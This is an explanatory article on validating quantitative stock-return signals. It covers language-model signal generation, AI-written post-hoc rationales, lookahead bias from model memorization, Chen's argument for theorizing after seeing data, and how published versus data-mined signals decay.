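Liu and colleagues combined many of these tests in an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. They gave it 66 items from company accounts and 24 operators, and asked it to combine pairs of economic themes, such as profitability and investment. For each of eight pairs, the model proposed five formulas in each of seven rounds, for a total of 280. It gave each formula a predicted direction and a short economic explanation. The model then received the results and used them to improve its next proposals.

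The researchers tested each formula on US stocks from July 1963 to December 2024, leaving out microcaps. The first screen was a Fama–MacBeth regression. Each month, it relates the returns of all companies to their rank on the signal the month before:

$$R_{i,t}=a_t+b_t\,\text{Signal}_{i,t-1}+\varepsilon_{i,t}$$

The researchers averaged the slopes $b_t$ over all months and calculated a t-statistic. A formula passed if its t-statistic was beyond 1.96 in the predicted direction. Of the formulas tested, 159 passed, 103 were not significant, eight were significant in the wrong direction, and ten failed to run.

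If the formulas had been worthless, about seven would have passed. The success rate rose from 44% in the first round to 78% in the sixth, compared with 34% for 99 simpler formulas that a program generated without a language model. But the model received results from the same data that the researchers used to judge its later proposals. It had also been trained on financial research, presumably including published studies of those same decades.

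Many of the 159 signals were variations on one idea. The researchers removed near-duplicates, then put the signals from each pair of themes into one regression and dropped the weakest until every remaining signal had a t-statistic beyond 1.96. This left 38 signals, 24 of which came from two of the eight pairs.

The joint tests ignored the sign of each signal's effect. Of the 38 signals in the researchers' list, 14 have a negative t-statistic in the joint regression, meaning that companies with higher values earned lower returns when the other signals were held fixed, the reverse of the stated hypothesis. This may be a side effect of including similar signals in the same regression, but a validator who cares about the rationale shouldn't count these 14 as confirmed.

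The 38 then faced stricter tests, each applied separately:

| Test | Signals that passed, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| Benjamini–Hochberg–Yekutieli correction, 5% level | 30 |
| Bonferroni correction, 5% level | 24 |
| Regression that gives larger companies more weight | 13 |
| Alpha against Fama and French's five factors | 8 |
| The same five factors plus momentum | 6 |
| Alpha against the q-factor model, a rival set of four factors | 5 |
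| Significant after controlling for the ten most similar published signals | 9 (of 34 testable) |
| The same, with a t-statistic beyond 3 | 6 (of 34 testable) |
| Significant in all seven periods and subsamples | 12 |
| Significant after 2010 | 16 |
| Shuffled months | 33 |
| Shuffled companies | 38 |

Correcting for the number of trials removed relatively few signals, but the correction counted only 365 tests and left out the decades of earlier research that had guided the model's search. Controlling for known factors removed many more. Most of the formulas predicted returns, but investors could already get those returns from value, profitability and investment factors.

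Liu and colleagues report that about six to nine signals survive the strictest tests, but that range is the number that passed each test individually. Only two passed both the five-factor test and the comparison with similar published signals, and only one of those also passed the q-factor test.

Those factor tests may have been too strict. The researchers' factor regression equation subtracts the risk-free rate from the long-short return. That is normally wrong, because the short sales fund the purchases and the portfolio needs no capital of its own. If their calculations follow the equation, every alpha is too low by the average Treasury bill rate, roughly 4% a year over this period, and some signals may have failed for that reason alone.

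The researchers write in their slides that two signals "survive everything". One of them, which Liu and colleagues call LeveragedPPEGrowth, multiplies a company's debt, as a share of assets, by the growth in its plant and equipment. The strategy shorts companies with high values. The signal was significant in all seven subsamples and had the highest t-statistic, 4.75, in the comparison with published signals. But its five-factor alpha had a t-statistic of −0.37, and its long-short portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.10. The researchers conclude in the paper that the signal is a new way to earn a known return.

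Only the other signal, UltimateAlphaComposite, passed both factor models and the comparison with published signals. It adds two rankings, one of which depends on the growth in capital spending multiplied by net new borrowing. The rationale is that companies that expand and borrow at the same time do badly. If company A raises capital spending by 20% and borrows 5% of its assets, the product is 0.01. If company B cuts capital spending by 20% and repays 5%, the product is also 0.01, because both numbers are negative. A strategy using this formula would therefore bet equally against both companies, but the rationale applies only to A. None of the statistical tests revealed this problem, which can be found by reading the formula. The validator could fix it by counting only companies where both numbers are positive, then check whether the return remains.

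The two signals are candidates for a test on new data. Liu and colleagues say the same of all the survivors. They suggest freezing the procedure on an early period, then testing on later years or other markets.

### Monitoring after launch

After launch, returns accumulate no faster than they did in the backtest, so they seldom show whether a signal still works. Suppose an investor expects 5% a year above cash with a volatility of 10%, and decides to stop if the three-year result is among the worst 5% that a working strategy would produce. The investor would then stop after a total loss of about 13.5% relative to cash. A strategy that no longer earns anything above cash would breach that limit only about 22% of the time. A tighter limit would catch more failures but also stop more strategies that still work.

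The rationale gives the investor other things to watch. For the inventory signal, these include whether companies with rising inventories still report weaker profits afterwards, and whether their share prices still fall when they do. If profits no longer weaken, the rationale no longer holds. If profits weaken but prices no longer react, investors may have learned to anticipate the weaker profits from inventories, and the signal's return will probably be gone even if it was good in the last few years.

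Some changes are visible within months. Trading costs and the fee for borrowing shares to short may rise as other investors adopt the signal. The factor regression may show that the portfolio has drifted toward cheap or small companies. The data supplier may change how it records inventory, which would make the signal's values jump across many companies at once.

It is easy to read too much into statistical checks for decay. Liu and colleagues calculated a t-statistic for every 60-month window and tested whether it had a trend. They classed 17 of their 38 signals as decaying and six as strengthening. But neighbouring windows share 59 of their 60 months, so the t-statistic drifts slowly even when nothing has changed, and an ordinary trend test will find too many trends. Running such a check every month also produces more false alarms. It is better to set the dates of the checks and the limits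 before launch.

A black-box model also needs to be checked again each time it is retrained. Many firms retrain their networks every year or even every month, and each new network may have learned different signs. The validator can repeat the experiment of raising each company's inventory and compare the result with the old version's. It also helps to keep running the old version on paper. If the two versions hold very different portfolios, the investor needs to find out why before trading on the new one.

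## What keeps a rationale from being invented after the result?

A researcher who already knows that a signal made money can nearly always think of a reason why it should have. Suppose the backtest of the inventory signal had instead shown that the companies that added the most inventory did best. The researcher could have explained that managers stock up when they expect strong sales, and that investors are slow to notice. This explanation sounds as sensible as the original rationale, and the backtest can't count against either one, because the researcher chose the explanation to fit the result.

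The psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) in 1998 for inventing a rationale after seeing the result. This used to take some effort and imagination, but a language model can now do it in minutes.

### Four theories for every signal

To show how far this can go, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, automated the whole process. They generated 31,460 candidate signals from company accounts and kept those that passed a series of filters:

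| Requirement added at each step | Signals left |
|---|---|
| Not a duplicate of another signal | 29,315 |
| At least 30 stocks in each period | 25,852 |
| Data up to December 2023 | 19,834 |
| At least 360 months of data | 17,074 |
| Significant return when stocks are sorted into ten groups | 7,102 |
| Also significant with five groups | 1,249 |
| Also with group boundaries set by New York Stock Exchange companies | 808 |
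| Also when larger companies get more weight | 640 |
| Also after controlling for six known factors | 183 |
| Also after controlling for closely related published signals | 96 |

The tests accepted effects in either direction, so the theories had to explain whichever direction the data showed. A language model, GPT-3.5, named each of the 96 signals. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then received the test results and wrote three complete academic papers about each signal, 288 in all, under the fictional author name I. M. Harking. Its instructions called for about 300 words of "hypothesis development" in every introduction, with economic mechanisms linking the signal to returns. They did not cover signals for which no mechanism existed.

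The 2026 journal version, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, repeated the exercise with 95 signals. This time Claude Opus 4.1 wrote four papers per signal, and the 380 papers took roughly 12 hours, according to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*. Novy-Marx and Velikov assigned a different theoretical approach to each of the four:

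- Slow diffusion of information: investors learn the news late, and the price catches up.
- Production-based pricing: the return reflects companies' own decisions, since they invest more when investors will fund them in exchange for a low return.
- Consumption-based pricing: the shares do badly when people have to cut their spending, so investors demand extra pay for holding them.
- No restriction: the language model could use any theory.

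The pipeline produced a case for both the slow-diffusion theory and the consumption-based theory from the same numbers, even though investors should expect the return to fade if they believe the first and persist if they believe the second.

The pipeline also explained the same ideas repeatedly. The working paper's appendix lists 37 signals that divide the yearly change in a company's common stock by some other item, and 22 that do the same with the yearly change in its debt issuance. Two explanations could have covered all 59, but the pipeline wrote 177 introductions for them. Some signal names are also wrong. "Inventory Efficiency Ratio" is the change in common stock divided by the cost of goods sold, and doesn't involve inventory. GPT-3.5 may have taken "stock" to mean goods in a warehouse. The error is clear from the formula, but a reader who sees only the name and a fluent introduction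 will probably miss it.

### What a plausible story is still worth

A convincing rationale is evidence for a signal only if real signals have one more often than worthless signals do. In the earlier example of 1,000 signals tested over 20 years, about 30 real signals and 24 worthless ones passed the usual threshold, so 56% of the discoveries were real. Suppose experts can find a convincing rationale for 90% of the real ones and 30% of the worthless ones. Keeping only the signals with a convincing rationale leaves 27 real and about 7 worthless, which raises the real share to 79%. If a language model can write a convincing rationale for all 54, the share stays at 56%.

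Novy-Marx and Velikov did not run their pipeline on signals known to be worthless, so they haven't measured how often it would produce a convincing story for one. But the pipeline would get the same instructions for those signals, and there is no obvious reason its stories would be less convincing.

They recommend judging an economic story partly by the new predictions it makes beyond the finding it was written to explain, which still allows researchers to theorize after seeing data. In the legend, Newton saw the apple fall before he had a theory, and the theory then also explained planetary motion and the tides. For the inventory signal, slow diffusion implies that much of the return should arrive around earnings announcements, while the consumption-based theory implies that the portfolio should lose money when households cut spending. A validator can check both predictions, even if a language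 model wrote the theories after the signal was found. These checks also count as tests, so four theories with five predictions each add 20 tests.

### Writing the hypothesis down first

One safeguard is to make researchers commit to a rationale before they see the result. Man Group, a large hedge fund manager, applies this rule to AlphaGPT, an AI system that its quantitative equity unit, Man Numeric, uses to find signals. According to AI Street, one part of the system proposes hypotheses, another writes the code, and a third checks statistical significance, risk and whether the signal makes economic sense.

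In AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT*, the portfolio manager Ziang Fang says that every idea needs a clear economic rationale and that nobody may change the hypothesis once backtesting starts. Neither a person nor the AI may flip a signal after seeing the results. The system logs its reason for each decision, developers inspect the code line by line, and an investment committee decides whether to trade the signal. Gary Collier, Man Group's chief technology officer, says in The Transcript Desk's *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth* that the system names the hypothesis and describes its rationale in plain English. Tushara Fernando, the head of data and AI, says it does this before writing any code.

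In the example of 1,000 signals, the ban on flipping lowers the false share of the discoveries from 61% to 44%. Of the 950 worthless signals, about 24 pass the threshold in the predicted direction and about 24 more pass in the opposite direction. A researcher who may flip signals keeps all 48.

Under this rule, an agent whose hypothesis fails can still drop it and propose the opposite as a new idea. Even an honest agent learns from its failures. In the 280-signal experiment, the language model changed its hypothesis about research spending after a result with the wrong sign. The new hypothesis comes before its own test, but the same historical data have already shaped it. Man Group acknowledges that more testing produces more bogus signals, and says it relies on validation checks and human review to limit them.

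Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery*, citing Bloomberg, reported that several dozen signals had been approved for live trading. In July 2026 Collier said that 15 or 20 models had gone through the whole process. One model may combine several signals, which could explain the difference. Neither account gives live returns, so it isn't known whether the rule has improved the signals.

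A permanent record of every attempt is a partial safeguard because it lets a validator count the trials. In *From Hypotheses to Factors* (2026), a study of cryptocurrencies, a language model proposes hypotheses and a fixed program tests them. The model can add to the log but can't delete from it, and the program records failures too. The program selected signals by fixed rules using only data from 2020 to 2022. The researchers then checked the signals on 2023 data and kept data from 2024 onward for the final test, in which the combined portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 1.55 after trading costs. *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery* also recommends separating proposing from testing, so that a signal's score doesn't depend on how convincing its rationale sounds.

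### What a language model may already know

Stating a hypothesis before testing it prevents an after-the-fact rationale only if whoever states it doesn't already know the result. Language models train on news, market histories and finance papers. If someone asks one in 2026 to propose a signal and then tests it on data from 1990 to 2020, the hypothesis may come from a paper that measured the effect in the same data. Human researchers have this problem too, but they have read far less.

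The clearest demonstration of lookahead bias concerns single events. Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients on 28 July 2020, and its shares traded as much as 318% higher the next day. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Meta's model Llama 3.3 only the company's name, its ticker and the date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell, with "unknown" as a third option. The model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up".

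The researchers repeated the question for tens of thousands of Bloomberg headlines and added the probabilities of "up" and "down" to measure how strongly the model recalled each day. Between 2012 and 2023, this recall score was at least 0.95 in about 23% of cases, while in about 42% the model almost certainly answered "unknown". Llama's training data ended in December 2023, and in 7,806 questions about 2024 the score never reached 0.0001. Before the cutoff, the model's recalled direction predicted the next day's return by itself, with a t-statistic of 3.53, even though the question contained no news.

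This shows that the model remembers, but not that its memory affects forecasts made from a headline. To test that, Gao and colleagues write the forecast as

$$\hat\mu_t=\mu(X_t)+\gamma\,L_t\,\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Here $\mu(X_t)$ is the best forecast from the headline $X_t$ alone, and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is the surprise, the part of the return that nobody could have predicted. $L_t$ is the recall score, and $\gamma$ is the fraction of the memory that gets into the forecast. Even a tiny leak can greatly raise the forecast's correlation with returns. Suppose a stock's daily surprises have a standard deviation of 2%, and the headline-only forecasts have one of 0.1%. Those forecasts have a correlation of 0.05 with returns. If 1% of the surprise leaks into them, the correlation rises to 0.24.

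If a model's memory of what happened leaks into its forecasts, they should work better on days that it recalls strongly. Gao and colleagues found this in the data up to 2023. A headline rated one step better, such as good instead of neutral, predicted a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher, and a one-standard-deviation rise in the recall score increased that effect by 0.067 points, about a third. When the model forecast companies' capital spending from earnings calls, the corresponding increase was 12%. The pattern was absent after the training cutoff, which the researchers count as further evidence of leakage. This comparison is weak because the recall score barely varied in 2024, so the test could hardly have detected the pattern. Heavily reported events may also have been easier to forecast without any leakage.

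A model can propose a good signal just because it has memorized that cheap shares did well for most of the twentieth century. Questions about a company and a date would not reveal this more general kind of memory. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) includes tests that come closer to detecting it. One checks whether the model has memorized how economic variables correlate with later currency returns. Another builds a benchmark portfolio from the currency returns the model has memorized, so that a signal gets credit only for what it adds. The study also checks whether the model has memorized the release dates of economic data, and compares two models over the period after the older one's training data end.

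Hiding company names does not reliably remove a model's memory of past outcomes. Gao and colleagues cite a study in which models often reproduced past economic figures almost exactly, despite masking and instructions to respect the historical date. A more thorough remedy is to train a model only on text written before a chosen date. *DatedGPT* (2026) confirms that text written after one such model's 2020 cutoff became steadily harder for it to predict, as expected if the model had never seen later text. The paper also splits forecasts contaminated by look-ahead into a clean part and a remainder. For three models, the remainder carried a premium of 12 to 40 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), with t-statistics between 4 and 11. However, training a separate model for each date is expensive, and such models are usually much smaller than the leading ones.

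Testing only on dates after the training cutoff avoids the problem completely. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the finance professor Michael Sury summarizes the paper *Profit Mirage*, in which the best AI trading agents lost at least half their performance once the test moved past the cutoff. Many had returns indistinguishable from zero. But a recent model has only a few months of unseen data. A signal with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has an expected t-statistic of 0.5 after one year and would take 16 years to reach 2.

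A language model that makes the forecasts itself can use its memory on every date in the backtest. If it writes a formula instead, anyone can calculate the signal without the model, and the formula holds no information about what happened to particular companies such as Kodak. The backtest can still be contaminated in one way, because the model may have chosen the formula knowing which kinds had worked. This resembles a search in which nobody recorded the number of trials. It inflates the backtest, but by far less than using a forecaster that knows each day's return.

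### Chen's case for looking at the data first

The economist Andrew Chen (2025), in *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing*, argues that theorizing after seeing the data is often the better method. He starts with a set of ideas, each with a true quality $\mu_i$ and a measured quality

$$\hat\mu_i=\mu_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is noise that averages zero. Theory rules out some ideas. A researcher who theorizes first picks at random among the rest, and a researcher who looks at the data first picks the one with the highest measured quality.

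Suppose that theory permits 100 ideas, and that each idea's measured quality is its true quality plus noise, both drawn independently from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The idea that measures best has an average measured quality of 3.5 and an average true quality of 1.8. A researcher who looks at the results first and picks that idea therefore overstates its quality by a factor of about two. A researcher who picks an idea from theory before seeing any results gets an unbiased estimate, but the idea's true quality averages zero. The first researcher's idea is the better choice for someone who wants a good idea, even though its measured quality is exaggerated.

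Chen adds that committing to hypotheses in advance doesn't remove the bias if someone later selects among the results. If 100 researchers each state a hypothesis and test it honestly, but readers notice only the most impressive result, that result is exaggerated just as much. An investment committee that funds the best of 100 pre-stated signals has the same problem.

The setup so far treats all theories as equally good, which leaves out the main argument for theorizing first. Chen therefore distinguishes good theories from bad ones by whether they can be used to separate strong ideas from weak ones before anyone sees the data. Readers see only ideas whose measured quality exceeds a threshold.

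Requiring researchers to predict before they see results helps weed out bad theories, an effect he calls Darwinian learning. His starting example has 100 ideas, and half of the theories are good. A good theory narrows the choice to the two best ideas, while a bad one leaves all 100 open. The ideas differ little in true quality (a standard deviation of 0.5, against 1 for the noise), and a result must exceed 2 to pass. If researchers must predict first, about 85% of the ideas that pass come from good theories. If they may look first, someone with a bad theory can choose the best of 100 results, which nearly always passes. The share from good theories then falls to about 28%, and the ideas that pass are 30% worse on average.

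Statistical learning is the opposite effect, the improvement in the chosen idea that comes from seeing the data. Chen proves that looking first gives better ideas exactly when statistical learning exceeds Darwinian learning, and he finds where the balance tips by changing one number at a time:

- If good theories can rule out only the worst 75% of ideas instead of the worst 98%, the two methods tie. If they can rule out less than that, looking first wins.
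- If ideas differ more in quality, the data become more informative. Looking first wins once the t-statistics across ideas have a standard deviation of about 1.75. Chen cites estimates of about 3.0 for signals that predict stock returns.

He concludes that looking at the data first is usually best in modern economics, where datasets are huge and theories, in his view, are of similar quality. He cites the comparison of published and mined signals as evidence that good theories of returns are rare. He also argues that researchers who want to find the best ideas should not follow plans that fix their analysis in advance.

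Chen's result assumes that theories rule something out and that somebody eventually tests the chosen idea on new data. Chen says that economic theories that nobody can refute "might as well be fairy tales". The pipeline of Novy-Marx and Velikov is a problem for the first assumption, because a language model that can justify any signal rules out none. Chen's model also assumes that the noise in the data averages zero, so it leaves out look-ahead bias and the fall in a signal's return when other investors start to trade on it. The estimate of 3.0 also may not apply to a new search. If a program tests thousands of formulas with little chance of working, their t-statistics will spread out little more than chance would produce, and Chen's own model then favours predicting first.

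### Choosing a signal and estimating its return

An investor needs a good signal, but also needs to know how much it will earn in order to decide how much money to stake. Chen's simple case, with 100 permitted ideas, shows how the available procedures compare:

| Procedure | Average estimate | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one idea at random, then test it | 0 | 0 |
| Pick the best of 100 results and believe it | 3.5 | 1.8 |
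| Pick the best of 100 results and halve it | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Pick the best on half the data, then measure it on the other half | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Halving the winner's result gives the right answer here because true quality and noise have the same standard deviation. This is the same kind of shrinkage as in the formula for the Sharpe ratio in the first section, and it wastes no data. But the investor has to know how much the ideas' true quality varies, and that requires a record of the whole search, including failures. If true quality had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the right correction would be to divide by five, and halving would give an estimate two and a half times the correct one.

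Splitting the data needs no such knowledge, although it finds a slightly worse signal. The researcher can explore the first half as freely as Chen recommends and write the rationale to fit it. Before opening the second half, they write down the formula, the direction and the rationale's other predictions, as Man Group requires, and then run the test once. The estimate from the second half becomes biased if the investor runs the same test on ten finalists and funds the best one.

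If a language model proposed the signal, its training data may have covered both halves of the sample. Only the months after the model's training cutoff are then fresh, and for most signals these will be too few to estimate a return. The investor can start with a small stake, based on a heavily shrunk estimate of the signal's return, and raise it as live results come in. Another option is to give more weight to the rationale's predictions about company profits, which one year of new accounts is enough to test.

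## Do signals with an economic rationale last longer than mined ones?

An investor who shrinks a backtested return to a realistic estimate must decide whether a good economic rationale justifies shrinking it less. Many finance academics believe it does. The economist John Cochrane wrote in a 2009 textbook, quoted by Chen and colleagues, that understanding the macroeconomic sources of risk is "the best hope" of finding factors that keep working on new data and in other markets. Harvey, Liu and Zhu argue in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (2016) that a factor derived from theory should face a lower statistical hurdle than one found by searching data, because theories rest on a few economic principles, which leaves less room for data mining. Chen and colleagues say that Harvey (2017) and Fama and French (2018) also assume a rationale helps, and they know of no test of that assumption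 before their own.

A signal with an economic rationale could be less likely to be a chance pattern, if people can seldom find a good reason for such patterns. A rationale based on risk could also protect the signal from competition, because investors who learn that its return is compensation for a risk they dislike have no reason to rush into the trade.

### How far returns fall after publication

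McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured how 97 published signals decayed. Returns were 26% lower between the end of the original study's data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication. A signal that earned 1% a month in the study would have earned 0.74% until publication and 0.42% afterwards.

McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that data mining could explain, and attribute the other 32 points to investors who traded on the published research. In support, they find that returns fell further for signals that had looked more profitable in the original study, and that portfolios based on published signals began to move more closely together, as they would if the same investors were trading them all.

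These averages cover signals with good rationales, weak ones and none. To find out whether a rationale helped, researchers needed a comparison group of signals chosen without one.

### The comparison with mined signals

Chen and colleagues built one from their 29,000 accounting ratios. They began with 212 signals from academic journals. They dropped five that earned less than 0.15% a month when recalculated, five with too little later data, and 29 from papers that had proposed more than two signals each. This left 173, from research published between 1973 and 2016.

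For each published signal, they searched the ratios for signals with a t-statistic beyond 2 in the years the original paper studied. They weighted the stocks as that paper had, equally or by company size. A typical search found about 6,000 signals, and they used the average return of those signals as the benchmark.

The researchers then rescaled every signal to average 1% a month in the original years, so that they could compare the share of each return that lasted, regardless of its original size. For example, if a published signal earned 0.80% a month in those years and 0.40% later, while a mined one earned 0.40% and then 0.20%, both fall from 1% to 0.50% after rescaling.

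After the original sample period, the published signals kept 53% of their return and the mined ones kept 51%. For signals with a backtested return of 1% a month, that is a difference of 0.02 percentage points a month. In *The Emperor Has No Alpha*, the quantitative trader Samir Varma reports 56% and about 50% from the December 2025 version of the study. Adjusted for market risk, the figures are 60% and 52%, but the mined signals did better after a further adjustment for size, value and momentum. Varma notes that the standard errors overlap. The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted the abstract by Chen and colleagues on his blog, commented that finance theory is "in even more trouble than we had thought".

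One possible objection is that the rescaling flatters weak mined signals. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only mined signals whose t-statistic was within 10% of the published signal's and whose average return was within 30% of it. The result held. It also held after they removed mined signals that had a correlation above 0.10 with the published one. They applied the same matching to the field's most famous signals:

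| Published signal | Return after the original years, % a month | Return of matched mined signals, % a month |
|---|---|---|
| Value (Fama and French, 1992) | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Momentum (Jegadeesh and Titman, 1993) | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Company size (Banz, 1981) | 0.15 | 0.42 |

Momentum beat its mined matches, but three cases are too few to say much about famous signals in general.

### What the search found

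Many of the mined signals had sensible rationales that nobody had yet written down. Chen and colleagues ran the search on data from 1963 to 1980, when journals had published only a handful of the 173 signals. The 20 numerators with the highest average t-statistics across 65 possible denominators all matched ideas in the academic literature, with the same sign. One was the change in inventory, the example from earlier sections. The table shows five of the 20, all of which involve shorting companies with large increases.

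| Yearly change in | Return 1963–1980, % a month | Share of that return earned in 1981–2004 | Share earned from 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventories | 0.66 | 122% | 22% |
| Total assets | 0.86 | 105% | 32% |
| Common stock | 0.81 | 66% | 34% |
| Long-term debt | 0.47 | 143% | 23% |
| Cost of goods sold | 0.60 | 87% | 23% |

With all 65 denominators, the program shorted the companies that had added the most inventory, as the rationale about unsold goods implies. Data mining could have found this signal in 1980 without any economic rationale, while the paper that Chen and colleagues cite for inventory growth appeared in 2002. The signal earned more in the 24 years after the search than in the years of the search, and weakened only after 2004.

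The choice of data made a large difference to how much mined signals decayed. Chen and colleagues formed 3,160 portfolios from the letters of ticker symbols, as Harvey had suggested. Those with a t-statistic above 2 earned about zero afterwards, and so did the top 5%. The ticker search was only about a tenth as large as the accounting search, so a larger search did not mean more decay.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A signal's return in the original sample is a lasting part $\mu_i$ plus luck. Theory improves on mining if, among signals with the same backtested return $\bar r_i$, the ones that theory allows have a higher lasting part:

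$$E(\mu_i\mid \bar r_i,\ i\in\mathcal P)>E(\mu_i\mid \bar r_i,\ i\in\mathcal D)$$

Here $\mathcal P$ is the set of signals that fit a published theory and $\mathcal D$ is the set that the program searched. The condition does not include the number of signals in either set. If a theory cut the 29,000 ratios to 290, but the ones it kept were no better than the ones it threw out, a signal with a backtest of 1% a month would have the same prospects as before. For a backtest of a given strength, the lasting return depends on the quality of the pool the signal came from. Validators still correct for the number of trials because a longer search makes the best result look more impressive.

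In the shrinkage formula of the first section, the quality of the pool is $s$, the spread of true Sharpe ratios that an investor expects among new signals. The ticker result is a good reason to set $s$ higher for accounting data than for ticker letters. The comparison with journals gives little reason to raise it further for signals that come with a theory. In this model, it makes no difference whether the theory came before or after the data. Chen later took up that question when he argued for looking at the data first.

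### Risk, mispricing or no settled explanation

Perhaps only some theories help, and Cochrane's hope was specifically about risk. Two of the researchers read each paper, picked out a passage that summed up its argument and used it to classify the signal. A 2010 paper, for example, gives a risk explanation, arguing that companies with a lot of real estate are more vulnerable to bad shocks and so have to offer higher returns.

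The shares in the table come from a regression in a version of the study earlier than the December 2025 one. The regression does not adjust for the calendar period.

| Explanation in the original paper | Signals | Example | Share of return kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for bearing risk | 34 | Real estate holdings | 34% |
| Mispricing | 105 | Share repurchases | 54% |
| None settled | 34 | Company size | 67% |

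The order is the reverse of what the belief predicts, but the differences are uncertain. Risk-based signals kept 23 percentage points less than all the others, with a standard error of about 15, so the t-statistic is only 1.6. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 51 points worse to 6 points better. The apparent weakness of risk-based signals could be due to chance, but they are unlikely to have a large advantage. The data are also strongly inconsistent with risk-based signals not decaying at all.

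The December 2025 version is more cautious. Chen and colleagues conclude that risk-based signals, like most other kinds, performed much like mined ones. Only signals from papers with no settled explanation showed some sign of doing better, and they call the advantage modest. Varma puts the advantage at 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the measure.

Varma concludes that the patterns that last are those that resist explanation. He quotes Peter Brown of the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, who said that strong signals that made a lot of sense would have been traded away long ago. That may be true of Renaissance's signals, but this study is poor evidence for it. The signals in the unexplained group, such as company size or the cash a company pays out to shareholders, are easy to understand. Their discoverers either declined to say why they worked or offered explanations of both kinds.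 Many also use past returns, which the 29,000 accounting ratios leave out, and Chen and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the group's advantage. Some of these signals, such as the momentum of whole industries, did quite well after their original years.

Mathematical rigour did not help either. Of the 173 signals, 24 came with a mathematical model, and six of those models were detailed enough to fit to real data. The more rigorous the model, the less of the return lasted, though six signals are far too few to show that rigour does harm. The real estate signal came with one of the six, a model of a whole economy that was solved on a computer and matched to many features of the American economy. The signal earned only 0.08% a month from the end of the original sample in 2005 to 2023.

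Chen and colleagues suspect that journals often label mispricing as risk. They cite surveys in which finance professionals, millionaires and finance professors gave little weight in their own investment decisions to the risks that matter in academic models. If investors ignore a risk, they will not demand a higher return for bearing it, so the return must come from something else. This suggests that a validator can check any risk rationale by looking for evidence that real investors avoid the risk.

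### What the comparison leaves open

Most mined signals, unlike those in journals, were never made public. If publication attracts traders, as McLean and Pontiff believe, that alone should have made published signals decay more than mined ones. Equal decay could then mean that theory did help screen out signals that had worked by luck, but that competition cancelled the benefit. A fund that keeps its rationale secret might keep that benefit because it avoids the added competition.

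The timing of the decay counts somewhat against this. Chen and colleagues say that peer review takes about five years on average, so a signal's first five years after the original sample fall largely before publication. If theory protected against luck, published signals should have clearly outperformed mined ones in those years, but their returns fell at a similar speed. However, a typical signal's monthly return has a volatility of 3.5%, so its five-year average has a standard error of 0.45%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify why published signals did not do better.

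A general drop in returns after 2004 may explain more of the decay than publication does. In an estimate that allows for both that drop and the end of a signal's original sample, the drop accounts for 57 points of the original 100 and the end of the sample for only 3, with a standard error of 13. Cheap computing and fast internet could have weakened signals with and without a rationale at about the same time. This does not bias the comparison, because the mined benchmarks cover the same years as the published signals. But it makes the comparison a weak test of how signals with a rationale hold up once other investors learn about them, since the change in technology may have obscured the effect of that learning.

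The mined signals also had some human judgement behind them. Accountants designed the data to describe how companies are doing, and investors have used accounting ratios for almost a century. The researchers kept only items reported by an average of at least 1,000 companies a year, and every formula was a simple ratio or a scaled change. A program that searches long formulas over hundreds of price and text fields lacks these safeguards, so a good result for simple accounting ratios is little evidence that such a program would do as well.

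Finally, academics and fund managers have different incentives when they explain a signal. An academic needs to convince referees and may choose an explanation after seeing the results, while a fund manager loses money if the explanation is wrong. It seems reasonable to expect managers to be more careful, but nobody outside the funds can check, because funds do not publish the signals they rejected or the ones that failed.

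### How little remains in larger stocks

For a large fund, signals with an economic rationale and mined signals may both be out of date. *What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026) measured the return of the median signal among about 200 published ones, before trading costs, in two periods and two groups of stocks. The group of larger stocks contains those that make up the top 90% of the market's value, up to 3,000 companies.

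| Median return, % a month | All stocks | Larger stocks only |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| From 2006 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In larger stocks since 2006, the median signal had a Sharpe ratio of 0.11 and a t-statistic of 0.45. A third of the signals lost money.

Some did well, and the best earned 0.66% a month, but someone has to come top even if every signal is worthless. Chen and Welch use the spread of the t-statistics to judge how much of the good results was luck. If all the signals were worthless, their t-statistics would still vary, with a variance of about 1. Any variance above 1 reflects real differences, so the adjusted return is

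$$r_{\text{adj}}=\left(1-\frac{1}{\text{Var}(t)}\right)r$$

The variance was 1.09, so about 8% of the spread was real, and the best signal's return shrinks from 0.66% to 0.06% a month.

That last figure is imprecise because, even with 200 independent signals, the variance of 1.09 could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction. If the true variance were 1.3, the best signal's return after shrinkage would be about 0.15% a month. The formula also shrinks every return towards zero, although the median signal earned 0.07%. Shrinking towards the median instead would leave the best signal with about 0.12%. None of these returns leaves much after trading costs.

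*Out of Sample Alphas* (2025) seems to contradict this, since it treats it as established that returns fall after publication but remain economically strong and statistically significant. The choice of stocks and years probably explains most of the difference. Chen and Welch agree that the signals were genuine discoveries, but argue that traders have since competed away the returns in the stocks that large funds can buy. Chen and Velikov reached a similar result in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*. The average return fell by about 50% after publication, by 72% counting only the years after 2005, and by 93% after trading costs.

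Mined signals also depend on small companies. Each year, Chen and colleagues picked the 20% of their mined signals with the lowest returns over the previous 30 years. Traded in reverse, with every stock given equal weight, these signals earned 0.59% a month over the 30 years and 0.49% a month in the following year. When larger companies got more weight, the returns were 0.38% and 0.16%.

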